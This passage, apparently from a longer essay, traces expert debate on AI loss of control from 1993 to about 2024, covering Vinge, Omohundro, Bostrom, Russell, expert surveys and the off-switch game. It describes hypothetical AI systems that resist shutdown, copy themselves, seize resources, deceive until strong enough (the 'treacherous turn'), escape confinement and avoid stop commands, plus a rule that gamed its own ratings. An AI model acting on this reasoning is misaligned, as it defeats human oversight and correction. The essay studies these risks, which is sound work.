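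The method also needs a complete list of harms, because the planner avoids only the harms on the list. An agent with the backup condition could free space by moving confidential personnel records onto a tape that anyone in the building can borrow. This would be safe by the paper's definition, even though it would expose the staff's private information.

Programmers could add a condition about confidential files, and then another each time something else went wrong. This may be good enough on one office computer, where the possible harms are few and mostly small. Weld and Etzioni didn't claim more than that. They described the paper as a call to arms, said they didn't know whether their conditions were the right way to represent harm, and listed the assumption of a static, fully known world as the most important one to relax. They also left out most of the second half of Asimov's law. An agent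 that had to prevent every harm it could might spend all its time looking for danger and never do useful work.

### Vinge and Warwick, who feared the outcome

A year before that paper, Vernor Vinge had argued that no such rules would hold for machines more intelligent than people. Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and was better known for his science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper he gave at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He called this change the singularity and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

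Vinge took the idea of an intelligence explosion from Good but rejected Good's hope that the machine would be docile. He thought such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He then went through the ways people might keep control of it.

One was confinement. Vinge asked his audience to imagine being locked in a house, with limited contact with keepers who think a million times more slowly. He thought that within a few years of the prisoners' own time, they could come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. At that ratio, a keeper who takes a minute to reply gives the prisoners almost two years to plan their next message. This is Wiener's argument about speed, applied to a machine with a reason to escape. The keepers could allow only yes-or-no answers, but then the machine would be much less useful.

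Vinge gave a similar reply to Asimov's laws. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than one without them, so competition would favour the dangerous kind. Weld and Etzioni's agent shows how this might happen on a small scale. It stops to copy files to tape and sometimes refuses orders, and an impatient customer might buy a rival program that just deletes things. But people do accept drawbacks for the sake of safety, as with brakes in cars, when they have seen what happens without it or when the law requires it. Vinge thought legal bans would fail here because each advance gave such a great advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. He had little evidence for this political claim in 1993.

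Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, had a more conventional position in the field. In *March of the Machines* (1997), he argued that humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, and that machines will become more intelligent than humans and so dominate them. The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true, because humans also evolved to compete for food, territory and status. Warwick needed a reason to think that machines would compete for anything. In the terms of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, he argued that machines would have the capability to dominate humans, but assumed they would have the propensity to do so.

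Warwick decided that people should upgrade themselves to keep up with machines. In 1998 a surgeon put a chip in his arm that let him open doors and switch on lights in his department. The technology news site *The Register* nicknamed him "Captain Cyborg", and many colleagues thought he was mainly after publicity. This reputation probably made it easier to ignore the better arguments for the same conclusion.

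### Moravec and de Garis, who were ready to build successors

Other researchers made nearly the same prediction and were pleased about it. Hans Moravec, a leading roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated in *Mind Children* (1988) that a computer would need about 10 trillion calculations per second to match the human brain. He based this on estimates that doing the work of the retina would take about a billion per second and that the whole brain does about 10,000 times as much. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010. They reached it in the early 2000s, but human-level intelligence did not come with it.

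Moravec expected intelligent machines to surpass their makers and eventually replace them. He saw the machines as humanity's descendants, and thought people should be no sadder about this than parents whose children do better than they did. Marvin Minsky took a similar view in *Scientific American* in 1994, writing that robots would inherit the earth but that they would be our children.

Hugo de Garis spent years in Japan trying to build an artificial brain out of electronic circuits that a computer evolved by trial and error, but the project fell far short of its aims. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted that billions of people would die in a war over whether to build godlike machines, which he called artilects. The war would be between Cosmists, who consider building artilects humanity's destiny, and Terrans, who consider even a small chance of extermination too high and would strike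 first to prevent it. The prediction frightened de Garis, yet he leaned towards the Cosmists and continued his research.

All four men would probably have said that machines were likely to be beyond human control one day, but Moravec and Warwick would have disagreed about whether people should try to prevent it. Nobody seems to have polled researchers about a takeover again in these decades, so it is not known how many of their colleagues agreed with any of them.

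After reading Moravec and others, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called in 2000 for people to give up some lines of research. John Seely Brown, a former head of the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, and Paul Duguid, a social scientist, then gave the best-known reply to such forecasts. They argued that the forecasts extend one technology's progress in a straight line and leave out the society around it, although governments, markets and users all change a technology as it spreads. This is a fair objection to de Garis, whose Terrans and Cosmists seem to have no option between surrender and war, but it answers Vinge less well, because he had given a reason why institutions would be too slow.

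### Yudkowsky and the smiling faces

Warwick's machines dominated people much as people dominate animals. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong way to reason about machines. Yudkowsky was self-taught, had no university post, and in 2000 had helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), he argued that resentment and the desire to rule come from human evolution, and that a machine would not have them unless something put them there. Unlike Samuel, who had said much the same when he insisted that a machine is not a genie, Yudkowsky did not find this reassuring.

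Yudkowsky's reason is clearest in his dispute with Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In 2001 Hibbard had proposed training machines to recognise happiness from human faces, voices and gestures, and then making this happiness the goal of superintelligent machines. Yudkowsky replied in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) that a machine with such a goal might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard objected that a machine clever enough to do this would never mistake such a picture for a happy person.

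Hibbard and Yudkowsky were talking about different mistakes. Hibbard was right that a superintelligent machine could tell a picture from a person. But it could still learn the wrong goal from its examples, as the coin-collecting agent later did, and pursue pictures of smiles as well as happy people. Even if it knew that its makers meant only happy people, that knowledge would not by itself change its goal. Yudkowsky's example is extreme, and he had no experiment to support it. Even so, Hibbard needed a reason other than the machine's intelligence to expect that training would pick out the right goal.

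In the same chapter, Yudkowsky wrote that such a machine would neither hate people nor love them, but that people are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". On this view, a machine that worked perfectly would still be dangerous if its goal were slightly wrong.

### Omohundro's chess machine

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who had worked on machine learning and computer vision, gave this argument its general form in *The Basic AI Drives*, which he presented in 2008 at the first conference on artificial general intelligence. The paper opens with a seemingly harmless robot that plays chess. Omohundro argued that without special precautions, such a robot would resist shutdown, break into other computers to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

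His argument begins with a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a score. The machine estimates how likely each outcome is after each action, and takes the action with the highest average score. Suppose the score is the total number of chess games the machine ever wins. It wins 10 games a day and would run for another 1,000 days, so it expects 10,000 more wins. Then its owner comes to scrap it. If the machine does nothing, it will win no more games. If it tries to lock the door and has a 5 per cent chance of stopping the owner, it can expect 500 more wins. It therefore tries to lock the door, even though nobody programmed it to fear death or to stay switched on.

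Similar calculations lead to the other drives. If the machine were reprogrammed to play draughts, it would stop winning chess games, so it gives reprogramming the same score as being scrapped. Omohundro's own example was a book-loving agent whose values an arsonist could change so that it enjoyed burning books. The agent would judge that future by its present values and try to prevent it. A better chess program would win more games, so the machine has a reason to improve itself. It also has a reason to acquire a second computer, which could double its wins, even if that computer belongs to a hospital, because its score counts only chess games.

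Omohundro argued that an advanced machine whose goal was to win real games would not simply find where its score was stored in memory and write in a huge number. It would recognize that a false entry leaves the number of real wins unchanged, and it would protect itself against such tricks. He knew of a similar trick in Eurisko, a less advanced learning program of the early 1980s. Eurisko rated its own rules by how useful they were, and one rule earned a high rating simply by adding its name to the list of rules credited with valuable discoveries.

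Omohundro called these tendencies drives because he expected them in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers explicitly counteracted them. Philosophers later named the general claim instrumental convergence. For the argument to work, a machine needs more than intelligence. It also has to know that it can be switched off, have some way of preventing that, and score outcomes over a long future. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, never tried to protect its power supply because it could choose only among chess moves.

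Whether resisting shutdown helps the machine also depends on the numbers. Suppose the owner only wants to switch it off overnight, which would mean four fewer wins. If it resists, there is a 1 per cent chance that the owner gets annoyed and scraps it. The machine's expected wins are 9,996 if it complies and at most 9,900 if it resists. A machine that depends on people will often do best by cooperating with them. This is reassuring only as long as the machine still needs them, and the same incentive could make a machine with such a goal look obedient while it is weak.

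Omohundro's argument is much more convincing for a machine whose score can always go higher, because such a machine always has something more to gain. Weld and Etzioni had chosen a planner that stops at the first acceptable plan, mostly because searching for the best one takes too much computing. If its goal is to bring disk use below 90 per cent, it has nothing left to do once disk use is below that level. Gallow's later result about randomly drawn desires also suggests that Omohundro claimed too much when he included systems of any design.

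A defender of the design claim could add a dont-disturb condition that forbids the chess machine to interfere with its off switch. But the machine could still copy itself onto another computer beforehand, and the copy would go on playing after the owner switched off the original. The programmers could ban copying as well, but they would then be back to writing a list of harms, and this time the machine would gain by finding any they had left out.

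### The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Its remit covered the prospect of machines that match or "surpass human intelligence", and what AAAI called the "myths and potential realities" behind people's anxieties.

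AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including the two chairs. Among them were Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, Barbara Grosz, Thomas Dietterich, Sebastian Thrun, Margaret Boden and Oren Etzioni, who ran his own poll on the subject in 2016. The panel had a great deal of technical expertise, but it included none of the best-known people who disagreed with the majority: Moravec, Vinge, Warwick, de Garis, Yudkowsky and Omohundro.

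The members worked in three groups. Horvitz (2014) later wrote in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* that one looked at the near term, one at more speculative long-term outcomes, and one at ethical and legal questions. After months of emails and phone calls, 19 of the 25 members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, which is genetic material cut and joined in the laboratory.

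The chairs chose the site partly for this association but stressed that the situations differed. In 1975 the biologists had recently paused some of their experiments, and their techniques were developing fast. Horvitz and Selman reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (August 2009) that AI, by contrast, had made steady progress that its own researchers openly found a little disappointing.

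Their interim report recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity, and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The long-term group suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It also wanted to turn attention to shorter-term problems.

This is good evidence that doubt was the prevailing view among leading AI researchers in 2009, or at least among those Horvitz and Selman brought together. It doesn't show how large the majority was, because the chairs reported no vote. The group wanted to share "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists", but the chairs did not set it out in their report. The closest they came was the remark about slow progress, which would be a reason to think the danger was distant, but not to think that people could control such machines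 once they had them.

The chairs also did not discuss Omohundro's argument in the report, although he had presented it the year before. They described the fear of losing control mainly as a public fear encouraged by novels and films. Selman later recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed too alarmist. Yudkowsky was outside the field and Vinge largely was, but Moravec ran a robotics laboratory and Good had worked with Turing.

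The panel's recommendations were less dismissive than its forecasts. Members agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behavior of complex computer systems would be valuable, to "minimize unexpected outcomes". Some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely the different kinds were. That request is a little inconsistent with the advice that scientists reassure the public about such an event, though the two may have come from different members.

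The short-term group asked for machines that could explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties, and for smooth ways to pass control between machines and people. It also advised preparing for malicious software that could learn and reason, which, as far as its members knew, did not yet exist. The ethical and legal group asked who should pay when an autonomous system does something costly that nobody foresaw, a version of Weizenbaum's question about responsibility.

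Six of the members presented highlights at a one-hour session of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in July 2009, according to the conference programme (IJCAI, 2009). The chairs had called their report interim because the final one was still to come. It was still called interim when it was reprinted in a book about the singularity three years later, as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012).

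## 2010 to 2016: leading AI professors take opposite sides

The chairs of the AAAI panel reported in 2009 that its members doubted a large-scale loss of control, but did not say how many. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed researchers between November 2012 and May 2013. They invited 549 people to fill in a short online questionnaire, and 170 (31 per cent) did.

### Four groups and one average

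In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports a 2016 survey, used a stricter definition, under which machines must do every task better and more cheaply than people. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and asked them to divide 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

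The table shows the average probability, in per cent, that each group gave to each outcome. Some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Group | Answered | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 2011 | 43 of 88 | 17 | 24 | 23 | 17 | 18 |
| Two conferences on AGI, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 28 | 25 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
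| Greek association for AI | 26 of 250 | 31 | 30 | 20 | 13 | 6 |
| 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 20 | 40 | 19 | 13 | 8 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 24 | 28 | 17 | 13 | 18 |

Müller and Bostrom summed up the last row as a chance of about one in three that the outcome would be bad or extremely bad. This figure is the average of the probabilities the experts gave, not the share of experts who expected a bad outcome. The average would be 31 per cent if every expert answered 31 per cent, but also if 31 in 100 were certain of a bad outcome and the rest were certain there wouldn't be one.

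The average also depends on who answered. People from the AGI conferences made up 42 per cent of the respondents, while *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) counts only the 29 most-cited authors as leading experts. If the four groups counted equally, the average estimate of the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome would be 28 per cent, compared with 21 per cent among the most-cited authors.

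The AGI attendees gave existential catastrophe three times the probability that the most-cited authors did, but they also gave a higher probability to an "extremely good" outcome. They put 52 per cent on the two extremes together, compared with 28 per cent for the most-cited authors. One likely reason is that they expected machines to advance much further, since someone who expects machines to stay near the human level has less reason to expect either extreme. Their median probability that machines would greatly surpass people within 30 years of HLMI was 90 per cent, while the most-cited authors' median was 50 per cent.

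Neither group is a neutral sample. The AGI attendees had chosen a field whose purpose is to build such machines, and they were answering the people who had just hosted them in Oxford. The most-cited authors had no such tie, but 71 of the 100 didn't answer. If those 71 had given the two bad outcomes a combined probability of 5 per cent on average, the average would fall from 21 per cent for the 29 who answered to about 10 per cent for all 100.

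Müller and Bostrom knew that sceptics might not answer their survey. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, told them that the questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time". To check for bias, they pressed 28 people who hadn't replied, and three then did. Two were from the group of most-cited authors, and both expected HLMI earlier than that group had. The third, from the philosophy conference, expected it earlier than that group's mean date but later than its median. Three answers are too few to show whether the survey was biased. At a conference at Dartmouth College in 2006, 41 per cent of those voting had said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, only 4 per cent said that the chance of HLMI would never reach 50 per cent. The Dartmouth question was more demanding, so the gap doesn't prove that sceptics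 stayed away, but one would expect such a gap if they had.

The question also didn't mention control. A respondent who feared mass unemployment could have put that under "on balance bad", and even "existential catastrophe" could include a nuclear war that people started themselves. The survey shows that the leading researchers who answered took the possibility of a very bad outcome seriously, but not how many of them feared losing control.

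### Bostrom's book

The researchers learned from the invitation letter that Bostrom would use the results in a forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. It came out in 2014 and brought together the arguments of Good, Yudkowsky and Omohundro in one long academic treatment. Bostrom argued that a machine could combine great intelligence with almost any final goal, so people should not expect it to become kinder as it became more intelligent. He also divided control methods into those that limit what a machine can do and those that shape its goals, roughly the containment and design claims, and found weaknesses in both.

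His most troubling addition was the "treacherous turn". A machine with a goal that its makers would reject has reason to cooperate only until it is strong enough to resist them. Good behaviour in tests is therefore weak evidence that the machine will behave well later, because a dangerous machine that was waiting until it was strong enough would pass the same tests as a safe one.

Researchers could look for evidence of this danger, though a critic could object that it is impossible to disprove. A machine is unlikely to become a perfect deceiver all at once, so if such goals were common, researchers should find clumsier machines that try to deceive them and get caught. In 2014 nobody had a machine capable enough for this test.

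### Russell and the variables left out

Bostrom was a philosopher, and newspapers mostly quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had written the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig. In May 2014 he, Hawking and two other physicists warned in a newspaper article that success in creating AI might be the last event in human history unless people learned to avoid the risks.

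Russell (2014) gave his main reason that November in *Of myths and moonshine*. He wrote that a system optimising a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result.

For example, suppose a farmer asks a system to grow as much grain as possible. A river supplies 100 units of water a day, and whatever the fields don't use flows on to a village. There are two variables, the water for the fields and the water for the village, but the objective depends only on the first.

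| Water for the fields | Water for the village | Grain in tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 4,550 |
| 90 | 10 | 4,950 |
| 100 | 0 | 5,000 |

The system chooses the last row. The final 10 units add only 1 per cent to the harvest and leave the village without water, but the system's objective doesn't include the village, so it has no reason to stop at 90. A farmer would probably have stopped much earlier without being told.

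The farmer can add a rule that the village must get at least 30 units. The system will then leave it exactly 30 and find other ways to grow more grain, perhaps by using so much fertiliser that the village can't drink the water. Weld and Etzioni's planner had the same problem with its list of harms, but the problem is worse here because an optimiser keeps searching as long as there is more grain to gain.

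Russell's word "often" matters because the system has no reason to change things that don't affect the harvest, such as the colour of the pumps. The danger is in things the system can sacrifice to better achieve its goal, and a powerful system could sacrifice many of them. The argument also doesn't show that the damage is permanent, since the farmer can see the dry riverbed and shut off the pumps. Russell addressed this by claiming that a highly capable system connected to the world's information and infrastructure could do irreversible harm, and that it would protect its own existence in order to finish its task. The second claim is Omohundro's and has the same weaknesses as his argument.

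Russell's argument about variables is still the strongest general case for worry from these years, because it requires neither malice nor an intelligence explosion. Wiener had made much the same point with his bottle factory, but Russell explained why a wrongly stated purpose tends to lead to extreme results. He proposed that the field change its aim from pure intelligence to intelligence provably aligned with human values. From 2016, he and his colleagues worked on a mathematical model of a robot with an off switch.

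Russell's position mattered because people had been dismissing the warnings as the work of outsiders. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes a *Popular Science* article that said of "genuine" AI researchers that "they are not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them". Russell had co-written the standard AI textbook, so he couldn't be dismissed as an outsider. He also described the problem in terms that AI students already knew, since his textbook taught them to build systems that maximise an objective. When he later wrote a book on the subject, Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) called it proof that top scientists now considered AI safety worth writing books about. Russell's standing led people to consider the argument, but it didn't make the argument any sounder or show how many of his colleagues agreed.

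### What the open letter committed people to

On 11 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, announced an open letter in Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015). Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time AAAI's magazine printed it as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Russell's name came first. The early signatories also included AAAI's president, both chairs of its 2008–09 panel, and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, leading researchers in deep learning (the training of large artificial neural networks), were early signatories too.

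They agreed that AI was progressing steadily, that its impact would probably grow, and that researchers should do more to make capable systems robust and beneficial. They wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". An attached document gave examples of such research.

The letter contained no estimate of the danger, no mention of superintelligence, extinction or loss of control, and no call to slow down. People who expected machines to wipe out humanity could sign it, as could people who only wanted better testing of driverless cars. Yudkowsky and Hibbard both signed despite their dispute over smiling faces. Bostrom and Oren Etzioni also signed, though they were on opposite sides the following year.

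So the letter is poor evidence that thousands of researchers feared losing control, but it does show that prominent people in the field were willing to publicly support safety research alongside Bostrom and Yudkowsky. This was not a big change for the two panel chairs, since their panel had already asked for research to "minimize unexpected outcomes".

### Brooks, Ng and Lanier

Rodney Brooks had headed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), an essay on the website Robohub, he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He thought people were confusing real advances in deep learning with progress towards machines that have intentions. A program can learn to label pictures of cats without knowing what a cat is or wanting anything. Brooks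 argued that to be evil towards people, a machine would need intentions, a deep understanding of human goals, and hands or other tools that could outdo human ones.

Brooks described the Roomba as perhaps the most purposeful robot in the world. It finds its way around rearranged furniture and circles over a patch of floor until it no longer detects dirt, but it doesn't know that people exist and treats anyone in its way like any other obstacle. These limits are good evidence that robots in 2014 were far from outwitting anyone. But a much more capable machine that treated people as obstacles would be just what Russell feared, even if it weren't malevolent. Russell thought that many sceptics were answering stories about evil machines and ignoring the argument about badly chosen objectives.

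Brooks had a stronger argument about timing. He cited a study of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950, in which experts had done no better than anyone else and had tended to say that it was 15 to 25 years away. He concluded that nobody knows when it will arrive, which means that he didn't know it would take centuries either.

Andrew Ng, chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu and a former member of the AAAI panel, objected more carefully, comparing worry about evil AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. It might be a terrible problem one day, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now" (quoted in Jezebel, *The case against killer robots*). He thought AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, and he didn't know what useful work anyone could do on the problem in the meantime. He was more concerned about people losing their jobs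 to machines. In March 2016, he said he didn't object to a committee studying the risk, "but I don't want to be on it" (Fortune, 2016).

Ng could understand Russell's argument and still object, because safety work on an unknown technology can easily be wasted, as a plan for air traffic control written in 1800 would have been. Russell later replied that the comparison with Mars fails because nobody is trying to move the human race there, while companies and governments are spending huge sums to make AI more capable. He wrote that a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

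That answers the suggestion that the problem may never arise, but it doesn't show that anyone could work on it usefully in 2015. Russell's own argument about variables is a better answer to that point. An ordinary optimising program can drain the river, so researchers could study badly specified objectives long before anyone built a superintelligence. But they couldn't know whether their solutions would still work on much more capable machines.

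The computer scientist Jaron Lanier thought the discussion was a distraction. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) asked readers to imagine cheap drones that kill people, directed in one case by teenagers or terrorists and in the other by an AI program. He argued that it makes no difference who or what directs them, because the harm comes from the drones, and society has to prevent people from doing harm with such things. This version of the containment claim is sensible advice about drones, but it does matter who or what is in charge. Police can arrest the teenagers, and the threat of prison may deter them, while neither measure works on software that can copy itself.

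Some researchers doubted that superhuman machines were possible. In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI*, Russell found it surprising that AI researchers would say this about their own field. The title of his 2014 essay refers to a similar case in physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and within a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good reason to distrust an expert who says "never", but it isn't evidence that a breakthrough is near, and many AI experts have wrongly predicted that one was.

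### Etzioni's poll and the reply

Oren Etzioni, who had written *The First Law of Robotics* with Weld, now ran the Allen Institute for AI. He objected to press coverage of the danger and to Bostrom's use of surveys, so he arranged a poll. In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous poll question to 193 of its fellows, people it had honoured for long and significant work in AI. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we will achieve" it.

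According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows, or 41 per cent, replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent more than 25 years, and 25 per cent never. In September Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He treated 25 years as the limit of the foreseeable future, and on that basis said that 92.5 per cent of the fellows placed superintelligence beyond it.

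Russell had taken part in the poll and chosen "more than 25 years". He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, which pointed out that Etzioni had never asked about a threat. Bostrom had written that his argument didn't require people to be "on the threshold of a big breakthrough in artificial intelligence", and he thought that the experts in his surveys gave too little weight to late dates. Dafoe and Russell wrote that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

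They were right about the main point. A fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 and saw a 30 per cent chance of disaster would have ticked "more than 25 years", and so would one who expected it in 2500 and saw no danger. Only the 20 fellows who answered "never" had ruled out a threat from superintelligence, and even they might have worried about weaker machines. Anywhere from zero to 75 per cent of the 80 who replied could have considered superintelligence a serious threat.

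The comparison with climate change is less convincing. Today's emissions cause later warming, and this reason to act early has no exact counterpart in AI. To justify starting decades ahead, Dafoe and Russell needed to show that the research would take a long time or that the danger could arrive sooner than expected. To support the first point, they noted that Wiener had clearly described the problem in 1960 and that nobody had solved it since.

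Their evidence about expert opinion was also weaker than they made it sound. They wrote that more than half of the most-cited authors who answered Müller and Bostrom saw at least a 15 per cent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. But 29 of the 100 invited authors answered, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people. This is better evidence about risk than Etzioni's poll, because Müller and Bostrom asked about outcomes and Etzioni didn't, but it doesn't show that most leading researchers were worried.

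The two surveys hardly disagree on timing. The most-cited authors in the earlier one gave a median date of 2050 for an even chance of HLMI, and only even odds that machines would greatly surpass people within 30 years after that. Most people with those views would have told Etzioni "more than 25 years". His poll is reasonable evidence that few AAAI fellows expected superintelligence soon, and it usefully corrected newspaper stories that made it sound close. But his headline follows only if nobody has to worry yet about a danger more than 25 years away. Ng held that view, but the poll didn't ask the fellows whether they shared it.

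In a response dated 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but maintained that his own article offered unique data on the risk of AI.

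## 2016 to 2022: arguments over off switches and built-in limits

People who doubted Russell's warnings often replied that we could simply switch off a machine that misbehaved. Some added that a machine would have no reason to resist unless its makers had programmed it to protect itself. Russell and three colleagues turned this into a small mathematical problem in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016), asking when a robot that could disable its own off switch would leave it alone.

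### The off-switch game

The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human, where U can be positive or negative. The human knows U, but she can't write down all her preferences, so the robot knows only how probable different values of U are. It has no interests of its own and tries to get as much value as possible for her.

The robot moves first. It can act without asking, which yields U; switch itself off, which yields 0; or tell the human its plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

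Suppose that U is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and that the human never makes a mistake.

| Robot's move | If U is +10 | If U is −20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask and wait | +10 | 0 | 8 |

Asking is the robot's best option because the human stops the action exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds whatever probabilities the robot assigns to U, the action's value to the human, as long as the human never errs and the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. The robot leaves the switch alone because the human's decision is evidence about U. A power cut caused by lightning would provide no such evidence, so the robot would have no similar reason to allow it.

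But people do make mistakes. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, asking yields

8(1 − e) − 4e = 8 − 12e.

The first term comes from good actions she allows, and the second from bad ones she wrongly allows. If she is wrong one time in ten, asking yields 6.8, so the robot still asks. If e is above 1/3, asking yields less than 4, and the robot does better by ignoring her.

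A robot that is certain U is positive gains nothing by asking, even if the human never errs, and it loses if she might wrongly stop it. A nearly certain robot has little more reason to ask. Suppose it has learned more about her and is now 99 per cent sure that U is +10. Acting yields 9.7, while asking yields 9.9 − 10.1e, where e is the probability that she decides wrongly, so the robot won't ask if she is wrong more than about 2 per cent of the time. That may be fine if its confidence is justified, but people most need the off switch when it isn't.

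Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought that a machine should sometimes ignore people. They gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and said it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. They also warned against making a robot as uncertain as possible about what people want, because a robot with too little information about this isn't much use.

### Criticisms of the game

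In the original model, people err mostly when little is at stake. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) thought this assumption was often unnatural and worked out the robot's best move for any pattern of mistakes. In the example, suppose the human wrongly stops a good action with probability x and wrongly allows a bad one with probability y. Asking then yields 8(1 − x) − 4y, which gives the robot more reason to bypass a cautious supervisor than a careless one. If she carelessly approves everything, asking yields 4, the same as acting without asking, so the robot loses nothing by asking. If she stops every bad action but also more than half of the good ones, asking yields less than 4, so the robot does better by ignoring her.

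The game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). In their example, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and the assistant knows which one its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

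| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to say no on the old system and yes on the new one, which yields 1 on average. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. So even when the human reasons perfectly and the assistant's goals match hers exactly, it should sometimes act without asking her. If it could tell her which code it had, she could safely make every decision herself. But Garber and colleagues also found cases where giving the human more information or allowing limited communication makes the assistant defer less.

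They also note that the original result holds only if the robot loses nothing by asking, as Freedman and Gleave had shown. In the first example, the robot stops asking even a human who never makes mistakes once it would lose more than 4 points by asking. Wiener's argument about speed applies here, because a faster machine loses more by waiting ten seconds for an answer.

Carey (2017) made probably the most serious criticism, in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. (CIRL is the mathematical framework behind the game.) The robot in the game may be unsure what the human wants, but its programmers have given it the right possibilities to choose from. Carey gave an example in which the programmers make a mistake. A system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. In one system out of ten, someone has typed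 a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so the system scores the risky action at 2 or 54. Both scores are higher than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human says.

An off switch didn't help, because the faulty system gave being switched off a score of only 0. The 50-point loss occurred in 5 per cent of cases, an average loss of 2.5 points, which was more than the human could win at best. Carey then added a separate, hard-coded rule that the system must stop on command, and the human could get an average of 0.9 points. But when the faulty system could avoid the place where the command worked, it did, and the losses returned.

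Carey argued that an off switch should depend on one small part that engineers have verified, rather than on the programmers having described human values correctly, because people need the switch most when everything else has failed. This is a strong objection to relying on the game alone. The game shows that a machine can have a reason to accept shutdown without a special rule, but that reason disappears if the machine is wrong about people in a way its programmers didn't foresee.

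### LeCun, Zador and the coffee robot

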